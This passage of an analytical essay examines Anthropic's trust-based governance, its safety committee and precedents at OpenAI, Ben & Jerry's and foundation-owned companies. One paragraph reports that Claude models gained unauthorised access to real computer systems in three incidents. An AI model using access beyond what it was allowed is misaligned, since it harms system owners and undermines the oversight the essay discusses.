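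The power has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to decide whether a Risk Report relies "heavily" on what rivals are doing, and the managers who write the report could emphasise the strength of their own safeguards and mention competitors only briefly. Second, the rule is part of a company policy that Anthropic rewrote in February and could rewrite again, whereas the trust's right to elect directors is in the charter. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets the required approvals before it goes ahead, and how it would settle a disagreement between managers, the board and the trust. These are good questions, and a trust with a secure majority on the board would be much better placed to answer them.

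The trustees can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, approve the reviewer, and receive regular safety briefings. An outside reviewer could be especially useful to trustees who aren't AI specialists, because they wouldn't have to rely on the company's staff to explain its tests.

It is less clear how often the trustees meet. Anthropic's announcements of Cuéllar's and Bernanke's appointments describe what trustees advise on, such as risks and effects on society, but include no meeting schedule or examples of advice. Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics, will also contribute to the company's economic research. That may be a good use of his expertise, but it means part of his work as a trustee is helping the company he supervises.

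If the trustees neglect these duties, very few people can take them to court. According to Sharma, outside stockholders must together hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing to enforce the trust agreement, and must stay above 10% until the case ends. That is close to a billion shares, nearly as many as Anthropic and its stockholders sold in the whole public offering, and worth around $80 billion at the offer price. The company, the founders' LLC and the voting trustees can also enforce the agreement, but the trust is meant to check the first two. The most useful enforcer might therefore be a single conscientious trustee who thought the others were failing.

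### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models. The committee's members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. The trust chose both of them and neither is a manager at Anthropic, so on paper this is a better arrangement than the nominating committee, where Daniela Amodei has a seat.

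Neither is a specialist in AI safety. Narasimhan's experience is still relevant, because drug companies have to show regulators that a product is safe enough before they can sell it, and he knows what it is like to delay a profitable product for more tests. But a regulator can forbid the sale of a drug, whereas Sharma describes the committee as helping with oversight and names the chief executive and the scaling officer as the people who decide.

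Sharma reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team checks every model before release for capabilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. Its handling of Mythos fits this description. The process has no fixed point at which the company has to stop.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which gave the committee something serious to examine. The company announced changes to its alignment and security work and planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An active committee might have insisted on these steps, but management might also have taken them on its own to keep customers.

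Sharma proposes that boards test their safety commitments by asking who has the authority to pause, whether the company can afford it, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules. Sharma suggests modelling a 90-day delay as an exercise. Anthropic could afford to delay a model for that long. Even if it earned nothing from its older models in the meantime, its minimum payments to the three cloud companies and the full cost of SpaceXAI's capacity would use about 7% of the cash and short-term investments it expected to have after the listing. Anthropic is weaker on authority, because the managers who would lose from a delay usually make the final decision.

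### What each side can make of this

Supporters can point to two costly or potentially costly acts of restraint within a few weeks of each other, at a company that had just taken $30 billion from investors. They can also argue that open conflict would be a bad sign. Good boards often work without it, because managers who expect the trustees to object to a reckless plan won't propose it, and outsiders will see no dispute.

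But such quiet influence works only if managers believe the trustees could act. Trust-elected directors lacked a majority for nearly all of the period, so a threat to outvote or dismiss the chief executive would usually have been weak. The best counterargument is that the trustees could have filled an empty seat whenever they chose, and managers knew it. I find this only partly convincing, because the trustees would have needed someone willing to join the board at short notice during a dispute with a famous chief executive, and the trust has never filled a seat quickly.

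Sceptics have the stronger argument on the RSP and the vacancies, but neither proves that the trust is weak or lacks independence. A trust can be slow and still be independent, and trustees who agreed with the new policy didn't necessarily do so out of weakness. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the trust's membership, thinks Anthropic's filing downplays how much the company is willing to give up for safety. If he's right, some of the restraint is real and Anthropic would rather not advertise it to investors.

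Critics who fear that the trustees have too much power have very little evidence so far. There is no public report of the trustees blocking a product, removing a director or costing investors money against the founders' wishes. But these critics are worried about what the trustees might do in the future, which a few years without such incidents can't rule out.

A restraint that the founders chose is compatible with all of these views. Deciding between them would take a case in which the founders and trustees disagreed and the trustees got their way. Such a case may already be recorded in the minutes of a meeting. Anthropic could help without revealing trade secrets by publishing how often the trustees meet, how many Risk Reports have needed their approval, and whether they have ever refused it.

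## How similar structures held up under pressure

Anthropic's founders and trustees have never fought in public, but directors with similar powers at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's have fought managers or owners. Those directors chose their own successors and could override investors for the sake of a mission. Nearly all of them lost their seats after they used that power. Foundations have controlled other large companies with much less trouble, though most of those foundations want the company to make money.

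### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Fried and Reiter write that the nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary, even though Microsoft came to hold 49% of it and employees also had stakes. OpenAI had warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

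OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, and Brockman resigned in protest.

The directors had the legal right to do this, and neither investors nor staff could vote to reverse it. But Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. On 19 November the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft responded by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever signed their letter, as did Mira Murati, whom the board had first named interim chief executive.

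The board gave in on 22 November. Altman returned, only D'Angelo kept a seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

The directors could have held out and let the company collapse, which one of them had said might be consistent with the mission. But about 90% of the staff would then have continued similar work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat believable and left the board with very little to gain by refusing.

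People still disagree about whether this was a fight over safety. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, while Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently at least part of the reason. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which gave employees no specific danger to weigh against losing him. They might have reacted differently to evidence that a model was unsafe. So the episode is good evidence that a board can't easily remove a popular chief executive if the staff object, but weaker evidence that staff will always choose growth over safety.

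Fried and Reiter also conclude that the directors defeated their own purpose, since Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start competing companies. This seems plausible, although nobody can know how safe OpenAI would have been otherwise. According to Gioino, neither new company gave mission directors power over investors. The risk to OpenAI's investors mostly didn't materialise. Two years later, the company valued the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

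Like the members of OpenAI's board in 2023, Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, own no stock, and depend on staff who do own stock and could work elsewhere. In a similar dispute, the trust would have less legal power than OpenAI's board had, because Dario Amodei, if dismissed, would still share control of the general stockholder vote with the other founders. Sam Altman had no such voting power when OpenAI's board dismissed him, and he still returned within five days.

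The trust does have one advantage, because its members elect directors but don't sit on the board. The OpenAI directors who failed to dismiss the chief executive also had to give up control of the nonprofit. If a dismissal failed at Anthropic, the directors elected by the trust could resign, and the trustees could stay and choose replacements.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept in 2025

SoftBank put investor pressure on OpenAI's structure again by making new funding conditional on removing the cap on investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a large stake but not control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the loss of control, and OpenAI changed the plan. The restructuring in October 2025 removed the profit cap but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation,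 in control.

The Foundation's powers appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in an agreement the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. These powers go well beyond those of Anthropic's trust.

| Power | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing directors | All of them | Four of seven, with a check on one |
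| Stopping a model's release | Yes, through its safety committee | Only by withholding approval in one exceptional case |
| Blocking a sale of the company | Yes | No |
| Share in profits | 26% at the restructuring | None |
| Oversight by public officials | Attorneys general of two states | No comparable arrangement |
| How it could lose control | By giving up its special Class N stock | By agreement of all seven founders and a stockholder majority |

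OpenAI's directors must also consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, whereas Anthropic's may weigh safety against profit. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep control even if it sold its whole 26% stake, because its votes come from the Class N stock.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the biggest difference to the outcome. OpenAI's managers had wanted to end the nonprofit's control, and the attorneys general used their authority over charities to prevent it. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or of the mission. Anthropic chose a purpose trust that isn't a charity, so if its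 founders and stockholders agreed to weaken the trust, no official would have the same standing to object on the public's behalf.

The Foundation's formal powers may still do little, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends this overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". But it means that most of the people who should restrain the company also direct it. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but its failure supports Weissman's broader point.

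OpenAI has since changed the membership of its boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that the heads of Nubank and BNY joined in July. In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees, to its board. He and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, attend meetings of OpenAI's company board only as non-voting observers, so both can judge a release without having a director's duties to the company's stockholders. Nobody has yet reported the committee halting a model that Altman wanted to release, so its strongest power remains untested.

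### Ben & Jerry's and the West Bank

Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission and the integrity of its brand to an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, who ran the company's staff.

Unilever and the board kept their disagreements private for two decades. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open. Fried and Reiter take this account from the board's later lawsuit, so it may flatter the directors. Still, it is a rare example of mission directors persuading an owner to give up savings.

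The public conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in the occupied West Bank was inconsistent with its values. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel, and he also sold it in the West Bank. The company said it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement, which the board publicly disowned. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law didn't allow a company to sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories.

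The board could refuse consent for use of the brand or go to court. Unilever controlled the money, the staff and the website, but it was also more exposed to outside pressure. More than 30 US states had laws against boycotts of Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock.

These divestments probably hurt Unilever more politically than financially. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's market value of about $150 billion. Fried and Reiter report that the company lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, while Gioino gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The board clearly caused Unilever serious trouble, but neither figure separates the effect of the boycott from other bad news, such as the disappointing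 results Unilever published that July.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued, arguing that the deal broke the 2000 merger agreement and conflicted with the company's "core values" (Fortune, 2022). The board settled that December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups, and later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

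The directors had therefore won some money for causes they supported, but on sales they got the opposite of what they wanted, because Zinger now held permanent rights instead of a licence that would expire.

Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board soon disagreed over the settlement, and the board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing it. Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum limited directors to nine years of service, including years already served, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. That left two directors, both linked to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

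The former directors call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful use of governance rules, as reported in BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and narrowed another, according to Mishra's *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit* (2026). Euronext reported that the judge ruled the directors could not sue on the company's behalf over appointments and removals, but could challenge the new eligibility rules. A court may still find those rules unlawful, but by then the independent directors will have been off the board for a long time.

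Magnum's method is the most relevant part of this case for Anthropic. Magnum left in place the directors' right to choose their successors but changed who could serve, so those directors had to leave.

Anthropic's founders could conceivably try something similar. Delaware law lets companies put qualifications for directors in their bylaws, which stockholders can generally amend. The founders control the general stockholder vote. The trust has better protection than Ben & Jerry's directors had, because its right to elect directors is in the charter, which overrides the bylaws. If the 2024 charter's apparent ban on weakening the holder of the Class T stock remained in force after the listing, a rule aimed at the trust's directors would probably end up in court.

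The two structures differ a lot in other respects. Anthropic's trust can elect a majority of a board that oversees the whole company, including its budget and chief executive, while Ben & Jerry's directors had to ask a chief executive chosen by Unilever to carry out their wishes. Anthropic also has no single outside owner like Unilever. Its founders come closest to that position, but unlike Unilever, they say they share the company's mission.

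### Foundations that own successful companies

The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk is a more encouraging precedent. The public can buy its shares, but a foundation appoints most of its directors, which makes a hostile takeover nearly impossible. Another foundation controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg. In the United States, a charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey.

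These owners show that trustees or foundation directors who choose their own successors can control a large listed company without driving investors away, but they are much weaker evidence that such people will give up profit for a mission. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for medical research and humanitarian work with money from the company, so its interests usually match those of other stockholders. Fried and Reiter cite research by Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who concluded that Novo Nordisk maximises its cash flows much as its competitors do.

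For the same reason, long survival or high returns at foundation-owned companies wouldn't settle the matter. A foundation can keep a company in business for a century by running it profitably and patiently, without ever facing a choice like whether to withhold the company's best product. A list of famous successes also leaves out any foundation-owned companies that failed.

Unlike these foundations, Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from dividends, so other stockholders lack the main reason to trust them. Even at Hershey, where the trust depends on the company's profits, Klick and Sitkoff found that trustee control had costs for investors.

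Bosch and Patagonia separate votes from profits in a way closer to Anthropic's. At Bosch, a foundation owns about 94% of the equity but has no control rights, and a separate industrial trust holds 93% of the votes. At Patagonia, a purpose trust holds all the voting shares and a nonprofit holds the rest. Neither company has significant outside investors, though, so their trustees don't have to decide how much of other people's money to sacrifice.

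Meta's Oversight Board shows that the legal form of a purpose trust guarantees little by itself. Meta created a Delaware purpose trust in 2019 to fund and protect the board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In the trust agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2019), Meta states that it intends to follow the board's rulings on individual posts. Meta can't revoke the trust, but the trustees need Meta's consent to amend the agreement, and the trust has no power over Meta's directors. Anthropic's trust has the same legal form and matters more only because it holds the Class T stock.

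### What these cases suggest for Anthropic

If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and most employees supported him, the trust would probably lose. OpenAI's board lost a similar dispute even though it had stronger legal powers and its chief executive had no special votes. The trust's chances would be better if some founders agreed with it, or if it could show employees why a planned release was dangerous.

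The trust is more likely to get its way in a smaller dispute. Unilever could keep the Waterbury plant open without embarrassment or much expense, and nobody had to resign. If the trust asked for another month of safety tests, the dispute would be more like Waterbury than like the dismissal of a famous founder. The comparison is imperfect because a month's delay could cost Anthropic billions of dollars if a competitor used it to take customers.

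Disputes that end quietly are also hard to count. Fried and Reiter's source for the Waterbury dispute is a complaint filed fourteen years later, and other boards may have won similar arguments that never reached a court. Famous breakdowns are much easier to find, which makes these arrangements look worse than they are. But trustees who give in without a fight don't make the news either, which creates a bias in the other direction.

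Even a complete list of public breakdowns would support only a very rough forecast. By November 2026, the arrangements at the three companies Fried and Reiter identified had lasted a combined 32 years or so, and two had broken down: 21 years at Ben & Jerry's before the public dispute, nearly eight at OpenAI and over three at Anthropic. If breakdowns happened at random and equally often at each company, a standard 95% range would run from about one per company every four years to one every 130 years. The companies are too different for that assumption to hold, so the real uncertainty is even larger. Several more years without a breakdown at Anthropic would barely reduce it.
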